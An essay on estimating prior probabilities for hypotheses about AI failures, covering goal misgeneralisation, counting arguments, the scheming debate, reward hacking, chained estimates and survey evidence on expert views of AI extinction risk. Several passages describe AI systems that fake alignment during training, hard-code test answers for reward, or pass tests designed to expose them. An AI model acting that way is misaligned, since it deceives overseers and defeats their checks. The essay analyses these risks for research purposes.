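The engineers can agree in advance on how to settle this. They would retrain 20 robots from different random starting points, run each through a simulation of that week, and count the statement as true if at least 15 reach 90%. The engineer who suspects a faulty reward can propose a rival statement, that the training reward function gives at least as much reward for leaving a parcel by the door as for putting it on a shelf, wherever the shelves are. If the rival statement is true, the first is probably false, because the reward function would also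 have rewarded leaving parcels by the door in the added training buildings.

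## Where a first probability can come from

The warehouse engineers now have two testable statements, one about the training buildings and one about the reward function, but no probability for either. Experts on AI failures mostly base such probabilities on past cases, the number of goals a system could have learned, theories about what training favours, and chains of smaller estimates. Rothman and Greenland complained that judgements of plausibility often rest on prior belief instead of logic or data, so we should ask what information each source contains.

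### Past cases

A first probability can come from a reference class, which is a set of past cases that resemble the present one. The probability is the share of those cases in which the event happened. Insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have had accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) use this example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* and suggest that the estimate might vary by 20% depending on the choice of data, which is accurate enough for an insurer. They add that no reference class is ever clearly the correct one, so the analyst has to choose by intuition.

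An engineer with good records of robot failures would face that choice at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the records look like this:

| Reference class | Failures investigated | Due to goal misgeneralisation | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All failures of warehouse robots | 80 | 12 | 15% | 8% to 25% |
| Failures in unfamiliar surroundings | 20 | 6 | 30% | 12% to 54% |
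| Failures in the first week in a new building | 4 | 2 | 50% | 7% to 93% |

The reference class most like the present case suggests the highest prior, but it contains so few failures that it is consistent with a wide range of priors. Two experts could answer 0.15 and 0.50 and both cite data in support.

Researchers mostly have toy experiments instead of records like these, and the failure rates in those experiments are poor guides to failure rates in other systems. The standard CoinRun agent's 41% miss rate depends on where the researchers placed the coins, so an expert who used it as a prior for a large language model would be basing that prior on the design of a game.

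Results from toy experiments apply better to other systems when they are stated conditionally. In CoinRun and in the maze games of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, agents learned a proxy when almost no training levels separated it from the intended goal. An expert on another system can sometimes tell from the training data whether it also contained a proxy that almost always coincided with the intended goal. If it did, the toy experiments help the expert estimate how likely the system is to learn that proxy. The expert still has to judge whether a large model learns as a small one does.

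In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that a simple agent trained on a game of keys and chests may come to hoard keys. But he argues that fewer misgeneralisations remain likely as systems become more capable and train in a wider range of situations. He thinks a system trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to make this mistake. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, about the strategy, it gave reasons why collecting keys without opening chests would be a bad idea.

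Thorstad is probably right about breadth, since more varied training breaks up accidental correlations, as moving the coins did in CoinRun. His conversation with GPT-4o is weaker evidence. It shows that the model can describe the intended goal, but goal misgeneralisation, as Shah and colleagues define it, only happens to systems capable of achieving that goal, so being able to describe it does not rule out misgeneralisation. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post about how training shapes what AI systems pursue, reports that current systems often hack their rewards, meaning that they score well in ways their designers did not want. Many of those systems could presumably also explain why that behaviour was wrong.

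### Counting the goals that fit

An expert without suitable past cases may base a first probability on the number of possibilities. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes a model that is rewarded for collecting gold coins in environments where coins are the only gold objects. A model that wants gold things in general will score just as well, as will one that wants small or shiny gold things, and the list is easy to extend. The expert may conclude that the model has probably learned a wrong goal, because many wrong goals fit the training as well as the right one does.

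This is a counting argument. Turning a count into a probability requires a rule, and people usually use the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some over others. But someone must first decide what counts as one possibility. For the warehouse robot, an analyst might distinguish three classes of goal it could have learned: the intended goal of shelving parcels, a proxy goal, or the goal of getting reward by any means. A colleague might consider "proxy goal" too vague and replace it with nine specific proxies, such as leaving parcels by the door, against the nearest wall, or on the first clear patch of floor.

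| How the analyst divides the goals | Possibilities | Proxies among them | Probability of a proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three classes | 3 | 1 | 1/3, or 0.33 |
| The same, with nine separate proxies | 11 | 9 | 9/11, or 0.82 |

The two analysts know the same things about the robot, yet the odds of a proxy goal are 0.5 for one and 4.5 for the other. Dividing the goals more finely has multiplied the odds by nine, the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of nine. The analysts can't solve this by agreeing to use the finest possible division, because there isn't one. For example, "by the door" can be split into "within one metre of the door" and "within two metres". With 99 proxies, the probability of a proxy goal reaches 0.98.

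Mathematicians have long known that a probability can depend on which possibilities are treated as equally likely. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, an online post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and a straight line joins two points on the circle at random. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer is 1/3 if the two endpoints are chosen at random, 1/2 if the line is drawn at right angles to a radius through a random point on that radius, and 1/4 if the line's midpoint is chosen at random from inside the circle. The answers differ because each method treats different possibilities as equally likely, and the question does not specify which method to use.

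The principle is sometimes useful. If a detective knows only that one of a thousand people in a town is a murderer, a probability of one in a thousand for each person is sensible, because people are natural units to count, whereas goals have no such unit.

Thorstad's paper contains an AI example of the same difficulty, although he presents it as an objection to a theorem. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain mathematical sense, most ways of assigning rewards to situations favour keeping options open. Shutdown leaves no options, so they inferred that most goals would lead an agent to avoid it. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down, which is one state, or enter a room with three states and stay in whichever it prefers. If four different rewards are assigned to these four states, one to each, the highest reward is in the room in three-quarters of the possible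 arrangements.

Thorstad then replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states in which the agent does harmless things like counting sheep and from which it can never leave. If Dreamland has twelve of the fifteen states where the highest reward could fall, the reward falls there twelve times out of fifteen, and the same reasoning implies that most agents would choose to count sheep forever. If we accept this conclusion, engineers could make dangerous agents safe by offering them Dreamland. Thorstad is inclined to reply instead that a sophisticated agent would treat twelve ways of counting sheep much like a single shutdown state, but this would mean that the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

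He also doubts that counting possible values shows how easily an agent could have had them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If blackmail and murder are added to the list of bad options, most ways of shuffling his values over the list favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one, because his upbringing shaped his values. This is a fair criticism of counting, but it does not show that training shapes an AI system's values as reliably as an upbringing shapes a person's, which people who worry about misaligned AI doubt.

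### The dispute over scheming

Researchers have argued about counting mainly in connection with scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims in order to pursue other aims later. In Carlsmith's version of the argument, a model that performs well in training without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as getting gold coins or getting reward. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, because performing well in training helps it to survive and gain power that it can later use for that goal. More kinds of schemer than of non-schemer would therefore perform well in training.

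Carlsmith does not accept the inference from "more kinds" to "more likely", which he calls the strict counting argument. He compares it to guessing where a man called Bob went for dinner. If Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, a strict count makes Chinese food ten times as likely. But Bob may prefer Mexican food, and someone who doesn't know his preferences might do better to spread the probability evenly over cuisines. Similarly, training may be more likely to produce one class of model than another, however many members each class has.

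A small preference in training can outweigh a very large difference in the number of possible goals. Carlsmith uses a made-up ratio of $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals to each goal that is not schemer-like. If each step of training can at least halve the set of goals still in contention, 100 extra steps would overcome that ratio, and he understands that training a very large model may take more than a million steps. In terms of Bayes's rule, 100 independent findings with a likelihood ratio of 2 cancel prior odds of $1:2^{100}$. This only works if the steps favour non-schemers, for instance because schemers perform slightly worse.

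He does find a looser version persuasive, which he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain well why training would avoid it. In *Summing up Scheming AIs section 5*, he asks why anyone would assume that training had produced a non-schemer if so many goals lead to scheming. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than humans, has coherent goals, understands its own situation, and was trained by today's basic methods on varied, long real-world tasks.

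Carlsmith admits that the hazy argument is "unprincipled and informal". He also suspects that it may move him only because he has spent so long among people who take scheming seriously, and is partly deferring to them. His report supports Rothman and Greenland's case for numbers, since readers can see the 25%, the conditions attached to it and his reasons for distrusting it.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack both versions with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. A network overfits if it learns its training examples but fails on new ones. There are far more ways to overfit than to generalise, because an overfitting network may do anything on the new examples. By the counting argument's reasoning, networks should therefore nearly always overfit.

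One network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all 992 examples has more than 430 million digits. The share of these functions that get even half of the remaining sums right is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate. Yet networks trained on the task do generalise. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training data and fail elsewhere, and usually found these bad networks close to the good ones, so ordinary training does not generalise because bad networks are hard to reach. In one experiment, the bad networks scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%, while ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5%.

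Belrose and Pope object to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to each possibility when there is no reason to favor any of them. They argue that it works for dice only because manufacturers design dice to land on each side equally often, and that nobody designed training to select each possible network equally often. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously in future systems is perhaps 0.1% or less.

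The main reply to Belrose and Pope is that they should have counted settings of a network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. A commenter on their essay, drawing on the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, points out that training selects these settings. Many settings can produce the same function, and simple functions have more settings than complicated ones, so someone who counts settings should expect networks to generalise, as they do. For the warehouse robot, suppose that 100 settings produce the intended goal, 10 produce each of the nine proxies, and 10 produce reward-seeking (these numbers are invented). The probability of a proxy goal is then 90/200, or 0.45, and splitting the proxies further doesn't change it because the settings remain the same.

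This reply saves counting from absurdity, but nobody can list the settings of a large network and check which goal each produces, so in practice the analyst must estimate how strongly training favours each goal. Another commenter asked what counting adds once we weight the possibilities by their simplicity, and it seems to add very little. The same commenter cited the CoinRun agents that trained with a few displaced coins. Countless strange goals would also have fitted those levels, but the agents mostly learned to get the coin.

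The overfitting example weakens the hazy argument less than Belrose and Pope claim. Before anyone had trained large networks, it was reasonable to take overfitting seriously. Experiments then showed that training favours functions that also work on new examples of the same kind. But a schemer also performs well on new examples whenever doing so serves its long-term goal. The evidence against overfitting therefore counts against scheming only if whatever makes networks generalise also makes them unlikely to scheme, and that claim needs its own evidence.

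A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* also defended these arguments by suggesting that, even if no division of the possible goals is correct, friendly goals would occupy a tiny share under almost any of them. The post's author replied that this is a counting argument about counting arguments, and compared it to counting DNA sequences. Of all the sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, most would produce a blob of brain tissue and hardly any would produce legs, but intelligent animals tend to have legs because natural selection favoured them. The author still gives counting arguments some weight, but less the further they are from how developers train AI systems.

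Moving someone from Belrose and Pope's 0.1% to Carlsmith's 25% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 333. But the two figures are hard to compare directly, because Carlsmith's assumes a goal-directed model that understands its own situation, while Belrose and Pope's covers future AI systems generally. Some of the gap may reflect doubts about whether models like the one Carlsmith assumes will exist, and we can't tell how much from the published numbers.

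### What training favours

If counting only works once we know which solutions training favours, an expert might do better to study that directly. Many researchers believe that training favours simple solutions. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the program needed to write out what the network does. In his simplified picture, a network's complexity is the sum of the complexity of its world model, its planning procedure and its goal. If two networks differ only in their goals, training should favour the one with the simpler goal. Schemers can have almost any goal, including very simple ones, so on this picture they have an advantage.

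Carlsmith tries to estimate how large the advantage is. Suppose a network has a trillion parameters and uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 complex concepts such as honesty. Each concept then takes up at most a million parameters, or a millionth of the network. But a capable schemer would also need a concept of honesty in order to fake it, so leaving honesty out of its goal could save only the parameters that mark which concept to pursue. If the network has $2^{50}$ concepts, 50 binary digits are enough to label any of them. At one parameter per digit, the label takes 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network.

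This estimate depends on a crude picture of how networks store goals, as Carlsmith acknowledges, but it suggests that simplicity may matter less in large models than in small ones. A large language model already has the concepts of a shelf and a door, so pursuing either may take about the same capacity. A small network trained only on warehouse images has to learn the concept of a shelf first, so a goal that doesn't need that concept could save a sizeable part of the network's capacity. If this is right, toy experiments may exaggerate how strongly simplicity pushes large models towards a proxy.

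Appeals to simplicity can also be circular. Some people call a hypothesis simpler when they only mean that it has a higher prior probability, which Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity. An expert who uses the word this way can't then cite simplicity to justify a high prior. Belrose and Pope make a similar complaint, and want researchers to look instead at the measured tendencies of networks, which they think count against scheming. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, while a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle sign that it could escape. The idea is reasonable, but they give it only a few lines and do not test it on anything resembling a schemer.

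Some measurements exist. Carlsmith mentions experiments by Mingard in which randomly chosen parameter settings produced simple functions more often than complicated ones, though he has not examined them in depth. Langosco and colleagues found that their maze agent preferred colour to shape. An expert with several such results could base a prior for the warehouse robot on data about how similar networks choose between proxies.

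A different approach starts from what training rewards. In their behavioural selection model of 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris treat an AI system as a collection of cognitive patterns, the pieces of internal processing that drive its actions. During training, some patterns lead to actions that get those same patterns reinforced, and these are the ones likely to influence the system after its release. The analyst draws a diagram of the consequences an action can have and asks which patterns would do most to bring about their own selection. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by one of the two, names three main candidates:

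- Fitness-seekers want reward, or influence after release, for its own sake.
- Schemers want that influence as a means to some other long-term goal.
- Kludges pursue a patchwork of proxies that happened to work in training, such as telling users what they want to hear.

A fitness-seeker, a schemer and a kludge can all behave the same way in training. For example, a coding model might learn to pass its tests by writing the expected answers directly into the program. A fitness-seeker would do this for the reward, a schemer to get through training, and a kludge because the trick had worked before. The likelihood ratio between any two of them for this behaviour is then 1, so seeing more of it doesn't help to tell them apart. They differ in what the system will do when it gets an opportunity that never arose in training. A kludge would probably not pursue a wholly new strategy competently, whereas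 a capable fitness-seeker or schemer might.

The behavioural selection model helps list hypotheses and predict where they will diverge, but it does not rank patterns that training rewards equally. It also leaves out changes in motives after training, an important omission that its author regrets not stressing. An AI system that reflects on its own aims, or exchanges ideas with other systems, may change what it wants, and this could be the main influence on its motives.

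Carlsmith suggests some pressures that might favour one candidate over another. A schemer has to work out why good behaviour serves its long-term goal and look for chances to defect, and this extra reasoning could slightly harm its performance. He guesses that this harm outweighs any benefit from a simpler goal. Whether a slight drop in performance matters depends on what he calls slack, which is how much underperformance training tolerates. Less slack would not protect against every wrong goal. The model that wants gold things in general gets full marks however strict the training is, unless training includes a gold object it isn't meant to pursue, such as a gold cupcake.

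### Multiplying the steps

Experts often find it easier to judge several small questions than one large one. A hypothesis that requires several things to be true can be broken into steps, and the probability that all of them are true is

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A)\times P(B\mid A)\times P(C\mid A \text{ and } B)$$

The best-known use of this method in AI safety is Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI. As Thorstad summarises it, the argument has six steps, all set before 2070:

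1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and can pursue goals.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Building aligned systems is much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned systems seek power over humans in ways that have a large impact.
5. The problem grows until humanity has lost all power.
6. This loss is an existential catastrophe.

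The breakdown helps critics say exactly where they disagree. Someone might doubt that such systems are possible by 2070, or accept the first five steps and doubt the sixth. Thorstad criticizes the third and fourth steps.

But each step still requires judgement, and modest differences between those judgements multiply. For the warehouse robot, three steps might be that every training building had its shelves by the door, that the robot then learned to head for the door, and that this habit, if the robot learned it, kept the parcels off the shelves.

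| | First engineer | Second engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Shelves by the door in every training building | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Robot learned to head for the door, given that | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| The habit caused the failure, given both | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| All three | 0.16 | 0.38 |

The engineers' estimates never differ by more than 0.2 on a step, yet one final probability is more than twice the other. Longer chains make this worse. With six steps, an expert who gives 0.6 to each gets 0.05, and one who gives 0.8 to each gets 0.26.

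Each step's probability must also be conditional on the earlier steps, and experts easily forget this. Carlsmith assumes at each step that the previous ones are true, but Thorstad restates them as separate claims. This works for disputing the claims one by one, but multiplying their separate probabilities can give the wrong answer. Suppose the second engineer puts the chance that a robot learns to head for the door at 0.3 for robots in general, but at 0.7 for a robot that has only ever seen shelves beside doors. Using 0.3 instead of 0.7 in the table would lower the final answer from 0.38 to 0.16, so asking the question carelessly could hide a disagreement between the engineers or create one.

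Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a long chain can make almost any outcome look unlikely, because the product covers only one route to that outcome. The robot might have left parcels by the door for reasons that involve none of the three steps. To find the total probability of the failure, the analyst would have to add the probabilities of the other routes, including the catch-all.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates estimates the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but warns of another problem, that averages mislead when the probabilities of the steps are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. In an invented example, an expert considers two independent steps and thinks the true chance of each is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1 or 1. The average for each step is 0.37, and the product of the averages is 0.14. But six of the nine possible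 combinations give a chance of 0.01 or less. Almost all of the 0.14 comes from the other three, in which at least one step is certain.

The average is still the right number for a single bet on the outcome. Someone deciding what to investigate also needs the spread, because finding out that one step has a chance of 0.01 would remove nearly all of the estimated risk.

Decomposition gives an estimate its logical structure, and any data in it comes from the answers to the steps. Decomposition is useful for AI failures because some steps are easy to check. The engineers can look at the floor plans to see whether every training building had its shelves by the door. If they all did, both engineers' probability for the first step becomes 1, and their final answers rise to 0.20 and 0.42. They then disagree only about how the robot learns and what its habits cause, which an experiment could test.

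### Whether the critics' case carries over

Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways in which a forecaster could justify a probability that AI will cause human extinction, and reject all of them. The first is induction from past cases, but they argue that no past event is similar enough to human extinction from AI. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither is evidence of whether people will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

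The second source is deduction from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones, and can use physics to help calculate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI. People have used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, but these estimates require much shakier assumptions and do not address the loss of control.

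The remaining source is subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers" and which differ by orders of magnitude for extinction. A forecaster's good record is little evidence that their estimates for very rare events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second will exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet to have a 95% chance of seeing the first score better, one would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

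Their criticism is about using these forecasts in public policy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a number must be able to justify the number to those people, and that nobody can justify these numbers. They do not object to such forecasts as academic work, and they accept that companies may find them useful. They also think that people can forecast nearer milestones in AI if the question is clear, because forecasters can then build up a relevant record.

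Their objections are much weaker for a mechanism that someone can test now. The two answers for the warehouse robot were 0.16 and 0.38. If an expert gave 0.38 to each of 40 similar hypotheses, about 15 of them should turn out true. If the real frequency were 16%, only about 6 would, and a result that low would occur less than 1% of the time if 0.38 were right. Forty retraining experiments might be expensive, but they are feasible, unlike a hundred million forecasts.

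The objection about past cases still partly holds, because suitable cases of goal misgeneralisation could exist but hardly anyone has collected them. Forecasting skill in one area also may not transfer to another. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody should believe an accurate election forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year. Likewise, an expert with a good record on warehouse robots might do poorly on language models. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem shows when misgeneralisation is possible, but not how probable it is. A first probability for the robot will therefore still be partly subjective, but experiments can correct it.

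Thorstad's objection leaves even more room for such probabilities. He accepts that some goal misgeneralisation and some faulty rewards will occur and escape notice, but denies that this is enough to conclude that AI systems would disempower humanity. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. The conclusion requires systems that care so little about human disempowerment, or so much about something else, that they would disempower humanity to achieve their goals. He says that no known case of goal misgeneralisation comes close to that, and that many involve very simple systems. All of this is compatible with a prior of 0.38 that the robot misgeneralised, but it counts against treating a high rate of small failures as strong evidence for a catastrophic one.

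*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a similar complaint in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that AI systems trained by anything like today's methods would eventually kill everyone. It objects that they offer no theory that data could refute. The engineers' statement about the training buildings does not have this fault, because the engineers agreed in advance which result would make it false.

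Scheming is a harder case because a schemer tries to pass the tests that would expose it. Researchers can in principle study scheming before any catastrophe, since it is a claim about what training does to a system's motives. But if a schemer passes a test as often as an honest system does, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the prior. Carlsmith expects that theoretical arguments may remain one of the main reasons for concern in the near term, and he sympathises with readers who are not persuaded by them. He lists three prerequisites that researchers can examine separately. A schemer must understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the current task, and believe that performing well now will later bring power to it or other AI systems. Experiments can provide data on each prerequisite, but estimating how often a system that meets all three would scheme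 still depends largely on judgement.

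## Choosing experts and how estimates differ between fields

When a probability depends largely on judgement, it also depends on whose judgement the organisers ask for. In estimating a prior for the warehouse robot, the choice of panel can change the answer as much as new evidence would.

### What a panel on goal misgeneralisation needs

No single profession knows enough to say whether the robot learned the wrong goal. People who train such systems know how often training data contain a proxy and which changes usually remove it. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, can judge whether a network represents anything like a goal. Psychologists know how to test what an animal or a person has learned by changing the situation and watching what happens, and they know how readily people see purposes in mere movement. Safety engineers have investigated many accidents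 with several causes, so they may take the catch-all hypothesis more seriously than a machine-learning researcher would. A forecaster may know nothing about robots but has practice in finding reference classes and expressing hunches as probabilities.

In a made-up example, robot trainers put the probability of goal misgeneralisation at 0.6 and safety engineers put it at 0.2. The organisers want to survey ten people and report either the mean or the median (the middle answer when the answers are sorted).

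| Panel | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 8 trainers, 2 safety engineers | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 5 trainers, 5 safety engineers | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 trainers, 8 safety engineers | 0.28 | 0.20 |

The median falls from 0.60 to 0.20 between the rows, even though no expert changes their estimate. A reader who sees only "the experts' median was 0.60" can't tell that a different choice of experts would have produced a different number. Organisers can avoid this by reporting each group's estimates separately.

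Researchers can also ask each expert only about subjects the expert knows. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, did this with 272 experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers and reasons in between. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and the experts estimated the severity of harm only for those in which they claimed expertise. 125 experts claimed expertise in "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", compared with 34 in environmental harm. Limiting experts to subjects they know produces better-informed answers, but Saeri and colleagues admit that experts may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in.

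People who have recently seen a very large model go wrong in training have some of the most relevant knowledge, but they are hard to recruit. Only nine of the Delphi panellists said they worked for a frontier AI company, one of the firms that build the most advanced models. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, invites people who have published at leading academic venues, where frontier companies now publish less. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, the organisers think these companies' researchers are probably underrepresented.

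Adding more people to a panel helps less if they all learned from the same sources. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which 241 language models from 33 developers answered one of AI Impacts' questions. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of the answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. Language models learn from much the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 people who had studied the matter independently. A human panel from one close-knit research community has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

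### How large the gaps are

The best-known comparison between fields comes from climate economics. For *Expert Opinion on Climatic Change* (1994), the economist William Nordhaus asked 19 people the same questions. Ten were economists, and the others were natural scientists, engineers and other social scientists. When asked how much economic output the world would lose if it warmed by 3°C by 2090, the natural scientists gave estimates 20 to 30 times as high as those of mainstream economists.

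Nordhaus specified the amount of warming, so the groups disagreed about its effects. The size of the loss depends both on how farmers and firms adapt, which economists study, and on which natural systems cannot adapt in time, which ecologists study. Because there were so few natural scientists, the ratio is only a rough measure of how the two professions differ. But it is large enough that an average over all 19 people would partly reflect how many economists Nordhaus had invited.

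Specialists and generalists are known to differ in their forecasts about AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts on AI and other dangers and 89 superforecasters estimated the risk of global disasters. The superforecasters, who are generalists with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, gave median estimates for AI well below those of the AI specialists.

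| Event by 2100 | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament for an extinction risk of "roughly" 3%, which is the specialists' figure. By Bayes's rule, a superforecaster at 0.38% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8 to reach 3%. There was also a gap for extinction from any cause, where the experts as a whole gave a median of 6% and the superforecasters 1%.

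Experts can disagree more within a field than between fields. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles from AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, which asked AI researchers how likely extinction or a comparable loss of human power was. A quarter of them answered 1% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more. Moving someone from 1% to 25% takes a likelihood ratio of 33, which is four times the ratio between the tournament's specialists and its superforecasters, although the survey and the tournament asked different questions.

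Prominent experts in the same field can also disagree widely. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists their estimates of AI "doom" as below 0.01%, 10–20% and 20%, respectively. A panel that includes only one deep learning pioneer could therefore get a very different estimate from that member depending on who accepts the invitation.

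### Whether the fields know different things

The simplest explanation for a gap between two groups' estimates is that one group knows something the other does not. AI specialists know how models behave in training, while superforecasters know more about how often predicted disasters fail to happen. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because they thought generalists lacked the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart, but they accept that this choice may have made the estimates less accurate.

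The tournament's participants exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly converged. If missing facts fully explained the gap, sharing them should have closed it. Either specialists had important knowledge that they could not easily pass on, such as a feel for how training goes wrong, or the groups disagreed for some other reason.

FRI also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions about AI and later checks their accuracy. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts did on 71% of the panel's questions. The experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. Leaders of the main AI companies expect considerably more progress than the median expert does.

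Expectations therefore rise with closeness to the technology. Knowledge could explain this, since people who work with the systems see their abilities first. But people who already expected rapid progress were also more likely to start an AI company or study the subject, so the same pattern would appear even if working in AI had taught them nothing about its future. People close to AI can also be more optimistic than the public about its overall effect. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults.

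### Who joins a field and who answers the survey

People who fear that AI will escape human control are probably more likely to take up AI safety research than people who find the idea silly. A survey of safety researchers could therefore find high estimates even if their research had no influence on their opinions. Selection can also lower the estimates in a survey of AI developers, because people who consider advanced AI too dangerous may refuse to build it.

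Two surveys from 2021 show how much the choice of respondents can matter within one small community. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group whose members tend to be very pessimistic about AI, ran one of them. He asked people working on the long-term effects of AI at several organisations how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The 44 respondents gave a median of 30% and a mean of 40%.

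Respondents' answers varied greatly by employer. The five people who said they worked at MIRI averaged 80%, while those who named another employer averaged 28%. Without the five from MIRI, the overall mean would have been about 35%. If MIRI staff had made up half the panel and each group's average had stayed the same, the mean would have been about 58%. These figures are approximate because some respondents named no employer and may also have worked at MIRI.

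Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed an overlapping group and received 75 replies. They asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, meaning the extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. The median was 10% and the mean was 23%. These answers were lower than Bensinger's, even though the question was broader, covering deliberate misuse as well as accidents.

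MIRI staff probably account for part of the difference, since only one of the 43 people who named an employer in the second survey worked there. But the respondents to Bensinger's survey who named other employers still had a median of 26%. The answer format may also have contributed. Bensinger let people write any number, while Clarke and colleagues offered a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have led respondents to think low answers were normal. Some of Bensinger's respondents also knew that he considered the risk high. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributed.

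Volunteers can be even less typical. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the opinions of an audience at Harvard University, who answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, while the median among AI researchers had been 5%. People who attend an event on AI and extinction presumably tend to be worried about it already. Other differences between the surveys may also have contributed to the gap. The organisers added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges to choose from instead of a blank to fill in, and AI had progressed for more than two years since the earlier survey.

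Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, published interviews in 2026 with 12 current and former employees of leading AI laboratories. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about one half, and another, Neel Nanda, put it at 10% or more. According to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech site SMARTmania, Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety team members are overrepresented. The interviews help explain why these people are worried but cannot show how common the worry is, although journalists sometimes report interviews as if they were a poll.

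AI Impacts chooses its respondents more carefully. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies (about 10%), and analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. On the main question, the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. A survey a year earlier, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), received replies from 2,778 researchers, and the median on the same question was 5%.

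With a 10% response rate, the people who did not reply could in principle change the result substantially. In three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5%, if none of the non-respondents would have answered that way, to about 95%, if all of them would have. We can therefore learn very little from the response rate alone, and the organisers need other evidence that the people who replied resemble those who did not.

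AI Impacts' *FAQ* provides some evidence about response bias in the 2023 survey. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most recipients would not have known that the survey included questions about extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people left when those questions appeared. Women were only about two-thirds as likely to take part as the average researcher and tended to expect less extreme outcomes. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to take part, but gave higher estimates of the risk. These measured biases would partly cancel out.

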